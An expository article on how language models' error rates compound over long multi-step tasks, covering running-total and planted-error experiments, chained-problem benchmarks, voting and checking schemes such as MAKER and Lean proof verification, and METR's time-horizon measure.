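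### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a total that started at zero. It had to reply with only the total, without written working. If the first two words were "alarm", worth 88, and "coach", worth −31, the correct replies were 88 and 57. The words served as the plan and the dictionary supplied the facts, so a model could fail only in carrying out the plan.

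The tests covered four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and three of Google's Gemma3, with 100 chains per model. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect at the first step. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its chains.

Success therefore fell much faster than pⁿ predicts. A reasoner with a constant accuracy of 99% per step would still have made no errors in 86% of chains after 15 steps. Its accuracy would have to be only 95.5% for that share to fall to half. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the chains went on, which is more direct evidence that the error rate was rising.

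Models did much better when tested on the separate parts of a step. When they only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two numbers, they stayed almost perfect over many turns. Their accuracy fell slowly when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Multiplying the accuracies of isolated lookups and additions would therefore have overestimated the horizon.

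Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, although nearly all the models had about the same first-step accuracy, so a one-step test would have missed the difference. The measured errors include failures to follow instructions as well as arithmetic mistakes. Roughly a tenth of the replies broke the formatting rules, which counted as an error. Qwen3-8B did this more often because it wrote out sums such as 39 + 51 = 90 when the rules allowed only the total.

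The experiment was partly a response to an older argument about long puzzles. Dziri and colleagues (2023) had documented failures on problems that combine many steps, and Shojaee and colleagues argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that models which reason at length only appear to think, since they eventually fail as a task gets longer. Sinha and colleagues answer that those models followed the right plan for many steps before failing, so their errors were in execution. This is plausible because small error rates compound. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 127 moves with 7 discs, 1,023 with 10 and 4,095 with 12. A model with 99.9% accuracy per move would solve these 88%, 36% and 2% of the time, which looks like a collapse even though no move is harder than another. A limit on output length could produce a similar collapse.

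### Errors planted in the history

Accuracy could have declined along the chain because the text the model reads gets longer with every turn, or because that text contains more and more of the model's own mistakes. Both increase together in an ordinary run, so their effects are hard to separate. Comparing runs doesn't help much, because hard tasks produce more errors both early and late. Wang and colleagues note that these differences in difficulty may explain part of the link between earlier and later errors in most studies of agents.

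Sinha and colleagues therefore replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so a planted error couldn't make the next reply wrong simply by carrying forward.

Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect called self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

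Making models bigger fixed the loss of accuracy over long, error-free histories, but not the loss caused by earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were close to perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. Their accuracy still fell as more errors were planted in the history.

Thinking did remove the effect. A *thinking model* learns through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of reasoning before each reply. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on were about equally accurate at turn 100 however many errors their history contained, even when every earlier reply was wrong. The reason could be the training, which rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations, or it could be that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. The experiment doesn't separate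 these explanations.

Other remedies were less reliable. Gemma3 models that were prompted to reason step by step, but not trained to do so with reinforcement learning, still self-conditioned. When models were prompted to recheck their previous total, Gemma3 did better in early turns but then filled its context window, and the thinking Qwen3 models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped considerably, because a shorter history contains fewer mistakes to imitate. This works here because the next total depends only on the last one, but many real tasks need information from much earlier.

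The effect of self-conditioning is harder to measure outside such tests. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar had happened in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text form). In one WebShop case, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. But an agent may also repeat itself because it can't find a better approach, and failed runs alone can't show whether the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

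### How far models get in a single reply

The same task can also come as one long list of words with a single total at the end. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list on which each model was right at least 80% of the time. The last column of the table shows that length converted into a constant error rate per step.

| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
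|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5 could handle a list five times as long as Claude 4 Sonnet could, although their implied per-step accuracies, 99.99% and 99.95%, differ by about 0.04 percentage points. All four models are from 2025, so the figures describe that year's frontier and don't indicate the current limit.

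The implied error rates count only mistakes that left the final total wrong, because the models could correct themselves while thinking and only that total was scored. The turn-by-turn version gave no credit for such corrections. The test also gives only one length for each model, so it can't show whether success fell faster or slower than pⁿ up to that length. With only 20 to 50 lists per model, a measured success rate of 80% could easily reflect a true rate of 70% or 90%.

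Another weakness is that numbers don't have to be added in order. In theory a model could learn to add many at once, and the task would stop being a chain. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which probably don't allow the same shortcut. No model could reliably multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but with it the models managed much longer products.

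The gap was similar for sums. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed on lists of more than six words, while DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3, handled lists of over a hundred. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* later found that without chain of thought (CoT, or written reasoning), GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of solving problems that take people about three minutes. That horizon had doubled about every 373 days, with an uncertainty range of 167 to 691 days. METR's seven-month doubling time for agents is much shorter than 373 days but falls within that range.

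### Which part of a step fails

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) followed up the running-total experiment with a 400-step task. Serval scored several parts of each step separately, because what goes wrong can't be identified from a falling success rate alone. In each message, Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, received a record containing a short code and two numbers. It had to number the record, copy the code, add the two numbers, and flag any code that had appeared before. Its replies stayed in its history, whether right or wrong. Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two machines.

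Results differed considerably across the three parts of the task. The model never lost count of the records in 8,000 steps on either machine. On the first machine, it got the code or the sum wrong in 0.4% to 0.5% of steps, with no clear trend. This is consistent with pⁿ, and a constant rate would give a 50% horizon of roughly 140 to 190 steps. But the data don't rule out a moderate rise, because the rate after step 200 could have been anywhere from 0.8 to 2.3 times the rate before it.

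The error rate for spotting repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. But the model missed repeats from 5 or 40 steps back no more often late in the run than early. The increase came from missed repeats of codes last seen 150 or 300 steps before, which could only occur late, and from false alarms, which became common once the model had seen many codes. The hazard rate therefore rose at least partly because the later steps were harder, which a single score for each step would not have shown.

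Serval also planted an error at about step 100 by raising the count in the model's last reply by ten before the reply entered the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, and its count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count came before each message, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs.

This harm differs from self-conditioning. Each new count was one more than the last, so every later step was right under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, but the final count would have been wrong. In the two-state chain, where each step is either on track or off track, the planted error did not change the rate of new errors. The repair rate, however, was close to zero without the reminder and at least one half with it.

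The error rates also depended on the surrounding text. When a block of irrelevant prose preceded each message, the count failed in all 20 runs on each machine, whereas it had failed in none without the prose. Any effect on the sums was too small to detect. An error rate from a clean test may therefore be a poor guide to the error rate of the same step in a cluttered transcript. These results come from one small model that replies without thinking, and Serval calls the counting task trivial.

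Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested OpenAI's open-weight thinking model gpt-oss-120b on a longer exact procedure, computing an MD5 hash. MD5 is a fixed procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit number. The model had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and copy four large numbers from one call to the next. The tools did the arithmetic, and one wrong digit would ruin the result.

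Of the 34 runs that produced an answer, 21 (62%) were correct. If every call was equally likely to be correct, that implies an accuracy of 99.75% per call. An accuracy of 99% would have given a success rate of only 14%. Another 71 runs never produced an answer, and counting them as failures lowers the success rate to 20% and the accuracy per call to 99.2%. Some of the 71 were development runs that Pai and Xian had aborted, so the accuracy per call lies between the two estimates. They did not measure the accuracy of isolated calls, so there is no independent value of p for predicting the success rate.

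The failures were clearly not independent slips at a constant rate, though. Nearly half of the 71 unfinished runs stopped within the first 24 calls. The model usually failed that early when the software removed its earlier reasoning from its history, so the pooled runs probably mix settings that work with settings that don't. Random slips also would not explain why seven long runs all skipped exactly the same stretch, rounds 40 to 47 of 64, when no successful run did.

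Removing old reasoning also complicates the explanation for why thinking prevents self-conditioning. Qwen3's software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may protect the model from its past mistakes, but the same deletion ruined gpt-oss-120b's performance on MD5. What a model needs to keep in its history seems to depend on the model and the task.

### Chains of whole problems

A step can also be an entire mathematics problem. *R-HORIZON* (2025) links existing problems so that solving each one requires the answer to the one before. If the first answer is 12 and the next problem contains the number 20, the 20 becomes "the previous answer plus 8". A chain counts as correct only if every answer is right. The predicted accuracy is the product of the model's success rates on the separate problems, which makes this an unusually direct test of pⁿ.

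The benchmark covers 25 models. The table compares some of the results with a simple prediction, which raises the average accuracy on single problems to the power n. AIME is a difficult American school competition, MATH500 is a set of easier competition problems, and R1-Qwen-7B is a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| Model and test | Problems in chain | Accuracy on single problems | Predicted | Actual |
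|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 5 | 93.7% | 72% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 5 | 92.3% | 67% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 5 | 87.3% | 51% | 24.6% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 8 | 93.6% | 59% | 11.8% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 16 | 93.6% | 35% | 0% |

In most of these cases, success fell much faster than pⁿ. The first row is an exception. The same model came within three points of the prediction on the 2024 problems but missed it by 38 points on the 2025 ones, even though its accuracy on single problems was almost the same in both years.

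Mistakes within individual problems accounted for much of the increase in errors and outnumbered mistakes in passing an answer to the next problem. Models also often stopped after answering only some of the problems. When they reviewed their work, they mostly checked the current problem, so they missed errors in earlier ones. The output limit of 64,000 tokens for the whole chain may have contributed. It was chosen to avoid cutting answers short, but a model that would use 15,000 tokens on one hard problem can't use that many on each of five.

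The most informative result comes from further training two versions of R1-Qwen-7B, one on single problems and the other on chains of four, with a reward for getting the last answer right.

| Further training | Accuracy on single MATH500 problems | Predicted for chains of 8 | Actual for chains of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 59% | 11.8% |
| Single problems | 95.6% | 70% | 8.4% |
| Chains of four | 94.6% | 64% | 50.6% |

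Training on single problems cut errors on them by nearly a third, but success on chains fell slightly. When the training used chains instead, single-problem accuracy rose by only one point, while success on chains of eight more than quadrupled. Nearly all of that increase came from closing the gap between the actual success rate and pⁿ. So better accuracy on isolated steps doesn't guarantee a longer horizon, and training can fix at least part of the shortfall in chains.

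The 2026 benchmark *LongCoT* tests chains much longer than sixteen linked problems. Experts designed its 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each problem has a short statement and an answer that a computer can check, but solving it takes tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning through a network of interdependent steps. Leading models can manage each step on its own, but the best scores at the benchmark's release were 9.8% for GPT 5.2 and 6.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

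A score that low doesn't require the error rate to rise along the chain. At a constant accuracy of 99% per step, a reasoner completes 231 steps without an error 9.8% of the time. Without a measured accuracy and a count of steps for each problem, it's impossible to tell from the total score whether the error rate was constant or rose along the chain. The models also had to find their own way through the network, so a wrong plan could cause a failure as easily as a slip in execution.

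Newer models also lose accuracy as sequences lengthen, at least when the steps are complex. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which each event must cause the next in a mechanically valid way. On one task, the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 dropped sharply at around five stages. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and of Fable 5.1 running inside the coding tool Claude Code, declined more gradually, but at 13 stages they were only about a fifth of what they had been on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra lost the least when it ran inside another coding tool, Codex CLI, so the decline depends on the software around the model as well as on the model. These stages are too elaborate and varied to test the formula, which assumes a constant p.

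### Puzzles of increasing depth

The fall in accuracy from 78% at depth 10 to 34% at depth 30, which Guo and colleagues use to support their rising-error model, comes from GPT-4o alone. The permutation puzzles had 8, 12 or 16 items, and each move swapped two adjacent items. Depth is the smallest number of swaps that produces the target order, though the grader accepted any sequence of swaps that produced it. Each model attempted 5,000 puzzles in each main condition.

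A statistical test on GPT-4o's individual puzzles rejected a constant error rate, and success fell faster than pⁿ. Guo and colleagues call this faster decline modest over the depths they measured, and it is much weaker than the shortfall in most of the *R-HORIZON* chains above.

Across the twelve models, the depth at which accuracy crossed 50% ranged from 19 to 31. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest figure, ahead of the larger o3 at 29 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 27. The reasoning models ran at medium effort, so their figures are lower limits. GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions on the running-total task, but that task, unlike these puzzles, supplies the plan.

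Some simple explanations don't account for the failures. Cutting Llama-3.3-70B's context window from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 left its horizon at about 28, so a lack of context space wasn't the cause. Encouraging models to reason for longer added about one percentage point, and telling them how many swaps the shortest solution needed added four to seven points.

In about a fifth of the failed attempts, the model stopped too early, as also happened in *R-HORIZON* and in the MD5 runs. The formula pⁿ has no separate term for this. Stopping early is a decision about the whole task, and its probability need not depend on per-step accuracy.

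Access to an exact solver made far more difference than any of the prompts. On puzzles deeper than 20, it raised accuracy from 17–42%, depending on the model, to 76–94%. The remaining failures came from the exchange between model and solver, such as a puzzle copied wrongly or an answer in the wrong format. Because the solver never made mistakes, these gains are the most that handing the work to a tool could achieve.

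## Raising per-step accuracy by voting and checking

An exact solver helped models on the permutation puzzles far more than any prompt did, but few tasks have one. Voting and checking are more general ways to lengthen a chain without a better model. The reasoner can try each step several times and keep the most common answer, or a checker can reject wrong steps before later steps rely on them. Both use extra computation to make fatal errors rarer, and both help much less when the same mistake keeps recurring.

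### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The idea is older than language models. Early computers contained thousands of vacuum tubes, and any of them could misfire. According to the history *Turing's Cathedral*, quoted on the blog Infoproc (2012), the physicists Brueckner and Gell-Mann showed that circuits could gradually improve a signal even if each part had only a 51% chance of being right. The mathematician John von Neumann discussed the problem with them in 1951 and lectured on it at Caltech in January 1952. The lectures appeared in print in 1956.

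Von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) begins with a memory circuit that keeps itself switched on but goes wrong with probability ε in each cycle. After s cycles, its advantage over a coin toss has shrunk to (1 − 2ε)ˢ of its original value. With ε = 0.5%, less than 0.01% of that advantage remains after 1,000 cycles.

Von Neumann's remedy was to run three copies of a machine and take the majority output. If each copy is wrong with probability η and the copies fail independently, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. For η = 1%, that is about 0.03%. But the part that takes the vote can fail too, so the error rate of the result is

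ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If ε is small, voting again at every stage holds the error rate just above ε. At ε = 8%, for example, it settles at about 10%. If ε is one in six or more, the error rate drifts towards 50% despite the repeated voting. The method is also impractical because each further stage triples the number of parts, so a calculation 160 stages deep would need about 10⁷⁶ of them.

A design that needs less hardware carries each signal on a bundle of lines. The signal means yes if at least 93% of the lines are on, and no if at most 7% are on. Extra circuits take votes among the lines to push a drifting bundle back towards all on or all off. For a computer with 2,500 tubes and parts that fail 0.5% of the time, von Neumann calculated that about 14,000 lines per signal would give eight hours between errors, or about 14 trillion operations. This was impractical in 1952, but adding a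 quarter more lines would make the machine 1,600 times as reliable, so the bundle only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of operations.

All of this depends on failures being independent. Von Neumann called that assumption unrealistic, since a part's failure rate may depend on its inputs and history, and may differ between parts. The design shuffles the lines in each bundle because a machine could otherwise retain its mistakes and perpetuate them.

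### Voting on each step

A language model's answers vary when it samples tokens at random, so one model can supply many votes. Suppose it answers the same step repeatedly until one answer leads every other by k votes. If there are only two possible answers and the samples are independent, the right one wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

To see why, take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, with j wrong votes and j + k right ones. Flipping every vote produces a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as probable as the second, whatever j is. The odds that the vote picks the right answer are therefore the odds that a single answer is right, raised to the power k, so voting multiplies the logit by k.

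The table shows the effect for a reasoner with 99% per-step accuracy.

| Lead required (k) | Average votes per step | Error rate after voting | 50% horizon | Success on a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 69 | about 0% |
| 2 | 2.04 | 1 in 9,802 | 6,794 | about 0% |
| 3 | 3.06 | 1 in 970,300 | 673,000 | 36% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 1 in 96 million | 67 million | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes the horizon about a hundred times longer. A task of a billion steps needs a lead of only five for a 90% chance of success, compared with four for a million steps. Von Neumann found the same logarithmic growth, but his method needed far more redundancy. With parts that are right 99.5% of the time, a lead of six would give the reliability for which he needed 14,000 lines. The difference is mainly because ordinary software counts the votes and almost never miscounts, whereas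 von Neumann had to build the voting circuits from the same unreliable parts.

Voting also makes the horizon more sensitive to per-step accuracy. With a required lead of three votes, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the horizon by about a thousand, compared with about ten without voting. If the task length is fixed, higher accuracy mostly reduces the number of votes needed. For a 90% chance of completing a million steps, a reasoner with 60% accuracy needs a lead of 40, which takes about 200 votes per step. At 90% accuracy it needs about ten votes per step, at 99% about four, at 99.9% about three and at 99.99% about two. The required lead is inversely proportional to the logit of the accuracy, so each additional nine of accuracy saves fewer votes than the one before.

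When there are only two possible answers and accuracy is below 50%, voting lowers accuracy further, because it multiplies a negative logit. With more possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common to win the vote. A reasoner that is right 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over six wrong answers gives the right answer four times as often as any one of the wrong ones.

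### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

Their system, MAKER, uses a separate call to a language model for each move. Each call contains the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no earlier moves. The strategy is to move the smallest disc one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, and both go into the next call.

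The system used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. In preliminary tests, its error rate was low enough that a lead of three votes would give at least a 95% chance of a perfect game. The error rate also changed little as the number of discs increased, so it was reasonable to assume constant accuracy here. At roughly one error per thousand moves, a chain of single calls would have a 50% horizon of about 700 moves and practically no chance of finishing. With voting, the system made all million moves correctly.

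Meyerson and colleagues also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or did not follow the required format exactly. Beyond about 700 tokens, roughly one answer in ten was wrong, usually because the reasoning had become confused and repetitive. One such answer treated a disc as free to move although the smallest disc lay on top of it. It then listed three legal moves instead of the one described in the instructions, and kept returning to the contradiction until it ran out of space. Few answers were that long, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it removed some of the mistakes that recurred when the model retried the same step.

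At three or more votes per step, the game took over three million calls. In general, the number of votes per step grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total cost grows as s × ln(s). The votes for one step can run in parallel, so the time grows only in proportion to s. The choice of model depends on the price of a call relative to the model's accuracy. Even perfect accuracy would not have justified the price of a million calls to the more expensive reasoning models.

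Voting needs few samples only when the steps are small. If one call made a thousand moves at 99% accuracy per move, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely right, and a vote between whole answers would need an enormous number of samples. Voting after every move corrects an error before the next move builds on it.

One perfect game is weak evidence about how often the system would fail, since a system that fails half the time could produce one. The voting record is more informative. After the third round, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, roughly as the theory predicts, except for a few steps that stayed undecided for longer.

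A bigger objection is that the experiment removed most of what makes long tasks hard. The prompt supplied a complete strategy, so the model never had to plan, and a short program could have followed the same strategy. The game's whole state fits in three short lists. Each step has one right answer, and software can tell instantly whether two answers match. In most office work or research, nobody knows the steps in advance, and two good answers to the same step may share almost no words.

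Meyerson and colleagues accept that they tested execution, not insight, and they leave open whether every important problem can be broken into such small steps. In a preliminary experiment, models also had to propose ways of splitting up a multiplication and vote on them. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers and about 95% of the six-digit pairs. This is a step towards automatic planning, though multiplication has a well-known method and a single right answer.

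### Mistakes that every vote shares

Sinha and colleagues got much less from voting. In their running-total task, they had Gemma3 12B answer each turn many times without writing out its reasoning, then took the majority answer. They used enough samples to match the token count of about one answer with step-by-step reasoning. Voting improved results only slightly. A larger model without voting did better, and Gemma3 12B reasoning step by step did much better.

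A reasoner with a horizon of 15 steps has a per-step accuracy of about 95.5%. If its errors were independent, requiring a lead of three votes would extend that horizon to about 6,600 steps. The small improvement therefore suggests that the samples tended to be wrong on the same steps.

One reason to expect this is that all the votes in a turn came from the same model reading the same history, including any earlier mistakes, so self-conditioning would push them all in the same direction. Another is that some answers were beyond the model's ability without written working. When each turn contained two words instead of one, none of the models Sinha and colleagues tested could keep the total without reasoning first. If the model's most common answer is wrong, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win.

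MAKER avoided both problems. Each call started from a short, correct description of the position instead of a long transcript, and the model reasoned in writing before it answered. The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other. Sinha and colleagues used their extra tokens for votes instead of reasoning, while Meyerson and colleagues used tokens for both. Neither experiment tested voting with a model that reasons in writing but has to rely on a long history.

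Shared errors also limit how much voting can help. If the model's most common answer is wrong at a share c of steps, its chance of completing n steps can't be much above (1 − c)ⁿ, however many votes it takes. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time and c is one in a thousand. Voting can then extend its horizon from 69 steps to at most about 693. To have an even chance of completing a million steps, the model needs c to be below about one in 1.4 million.

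MAKER came close to such a failure. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of one in a thousand, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. There were many more such steps, especially before Meyerson and colleagues discarded malformed answers. Step 10,241 took 18 votes, and under the voting rule at least eight of those must have been wrong. The position listed each peg's discs from bottom to top, and in the wrong answers the model mistook one peg's bottom disc for its top disc. It then wrote the moved disc in different places in the list, which split the wrong votes between two candidates. If it had always written the disc in the same place, the mistake might have won.

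Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote or using different models. But different models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions both got wrong. The pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in a set of 349 models and 60% of the time in another set of 71, about double the baseline rates or more. Pairs of more accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often. So as models improve, they make fewer errors, but a second model may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

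*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. No method of counting the models' votes could have recovered the official answers to those questions. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer to a question. Instead, all 37 gave the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did on six others. Some of the 160 questions may have a mistake in the answer key, and today's models would get many of the others right.

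Someone choosing models for a vote therefore needs to know both how accurate the models are and how often they fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring joint failure by pairing two models' repeated answers to the same question, setting aside the pairs in which both are right, and calculating the share of the rest in which both give the same wrong answer. Pairs of models with identical test scores could differ greatly on this measure.

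### Checking instead of voting

A checker accepts or rejects each proposed step, and after a rejection the reasoner tries again. Suppose a reasoner with 99% accuracy proposes 10,000 steps, of which 9,900 are right and 100 are wrong. A checker that accepts 95% of right steps and 5% of wrong ones lets through 9,405 right steps and 5 wrong ones. This raises the odds that an accepted step is right from 99:1 to 1,881:1, and the 50% horizon from 69 steps to about 1,300.

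In general, if the checker accepts right steps at rate b and wrong ones at rate a,

odds after checking = (p / (1 − p)) × (b / a).

Checking therefore adds ln(b/a) to the logit, while voting multiplies the logit. In the example, checking adds 2.9, which is slightly more than one extra nine of accuracy, and the reasoner needs only about 6% more attempts.

Only the ratio of b to a affects accuracy, so a strict checker can be better than a lenient one. If a checker rejects half of all right steps but accepts only 0.5% of wrong ones, the ratio is 100 instead of 19. The reasoner then needs about twice as many attempts, which is acceptable when each attempt takes little time or compute. The check has to come before the step takes effect, because rejecting a payment after the money has been sent does little good.

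A checker can't make up for a very weak reasoner unless a is very small. With the 95% and 5% rates, if a reasoner is right 1% of the time, 84% of the steps the checker accepts are still wrong.

If two checkers make independent mistakes, each multiplies the odds that an accepted step is correct, so two with the rates above would raise those odds 361-fold. But if the second checker accepts half of the wrong steps that the first one accepted, the odds rise only 36-fold. A second language model may well have this weakness as a checker, because it finds the same wrong answers plausible. A checker that works differently, such as a program that runs the code or recalculates the sum, is less likely to make the same mistakes as the reasoner.

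As a approaches zero, the odds and the horizon both grow without limit. The reasoner's accuracy then affects only the number of attempts needed. If the checker also accepts every right step, a reasoner needs an average of 1/p attempts per step: 100 at 1% accuracy, two at 50%, and 1.01 at 99%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lets an unchecked chain run ten times longer, but with this checker it reduces the number of attempts by less than 1%.

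### Proofs that a machine checks

Mathematics comes closest to this ideal. Lean, a programming language for proofs, breaks each proof into elementary inferences, and a small program called the kernel checks each one against fixed rules. A wrong inference can get through only if the kernel, the computer or an axiom that the proof relies on is faulty. People can test for most such faults by running the proof through other checkers and listing its axioms, so a is close to zero.

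In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company formulated its results fully in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working with Levent Alpöge on a separate project in the same area, also reported Lean-verified proofs.

Suppose a proof has ten million lines and a single wrong one would ruin it. An author working without a checker would need an error rate below one in 14 million lines for an even chance of getting them all right. An author working with Lean can be far less accurate, because Lean can reject each wrong line until the author gets it right. A finished proof is therefore poor evidence of its author's per-step accuracy, and estimating that accuracy would require a record of the rejected attempts.

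Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but it doesn't check whether that statement is the one people care about. A small mistake in a definition can turn a hard theorem into an easy one. For example, Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, assigns the value zero to an infinite sum that doesn't converge. If an author accidentally defines a quantity by such a sum, the quantity is zero, so proving that it is never negative is easy, but the result isn't about the quantity the author had in mind.

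A discussion in the Lean community's chat archive concerns a claimed Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. After criticism, its author admitted not fully understanding how Lean handles restrictions on a function's domain, and posted a rebuilt version. The new version compiled cleanly, contained no axioms or placeholders of its own, and proved the hypothesis "as a biconditional lemma". A biconditional shows only that two statements are both true or both false, so whether this one proved the hypothesis depended on the other statement and on every definition in both, which a clean compilation can't settle.

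The best protection is a statement that other people have already written and examined. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe adding the Riemann zeta function and a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib. They also proved known theorems about the same objects, such as Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. These proofs help test the definitions, because a badly wrong definition would probably make some of the theorems false.

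Reading the statement and its definitions is also a chain of steps that people can get wrong, but the chain is short. If a theorem rests on 50 definitions and a reader judges each correctly 99.9% of the time, the chance of getting them all right is about 95%, however long the proof is.

Lean also doesn't check whether a valid step is useful. A model can prove true lemmas indefinitely without getting any closer to the theorem. For a long proof, p therefore has to mean the chance that a step is both valid and part of a route to the goal, and Lean checks only validity.

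## How agents' success falls with task length on benchmarks

Most of the work people want from AI agents doesn't divide into countable steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and looks at how an agent's success rate falls as that length increases. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Time horizons are given in human working time. When agents complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than people.

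### How METR finds a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and times them. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, about four people usually try each task, and METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For the 29% of tasks without valid human times, for example because too few people succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate. The 228 tasks METR was using in early 2026 range from questions that take a second to projects that take about 30 hours.

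Agents then attempt each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. For each agent, METR fits a straight line to the logit of success against the logarithm of human time:

logit of success = β × ln(h/t).

Here t is the task's human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Removing the logarithms gives

odds of success = (h/t)^β.

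When the task length t equals h, the odds of success are 1, so the agent succeeds half the time. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model when METR introduced the measure in 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The second is about a quarter of the first, so β is close to 1. The model's odds of success were therefore roughly its 50% horizon divided by the task's length, or about 4 to 1 on a 15-minute task and 1 to 4 on a four-hour task.

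In this model, each doubling of the horizon adds 0.69 × β to the logit of success on a task of any length. With β = 1, this doubles the odds of success. The table shows how the success rate on a four-hour task changes as the horizon grows, both under METR's curve and under a constant hazard rate, where each doubling of the horizon replaces the success rate with its square root.

| 50% horizon | Success on a four-hour task, METR's curve with β = 1 | Success with a constant hazard rate |
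|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20% | 6% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 67% | 71% |
| 16 hours | 80% | 84% |
| 32 hours | 89% | 92% |
| 64 hours | 94% | 96% |

The two models differ most when the agent usually fails. Once it usually succeeds, each doubling in both models removes close to half of the remaining failures.

METR's standard method fits a separate slope for each agent. In a review of its modelling choices, METR (2026) found that a single slope for all agents better predicted success on unseen groups of tasks. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 imply that this shared slope is about 0.84, so doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8.

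All of this assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the shape of the relationship from data on 26 AI models. Difficulty rose almost in a straight line over most of the range but barely changed between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted unseen results better than the straight line did. The flat stretch mostly affects how to interpret progress in 2023 and 2024, since the best models' horizons have been well above 30 minutes since then.

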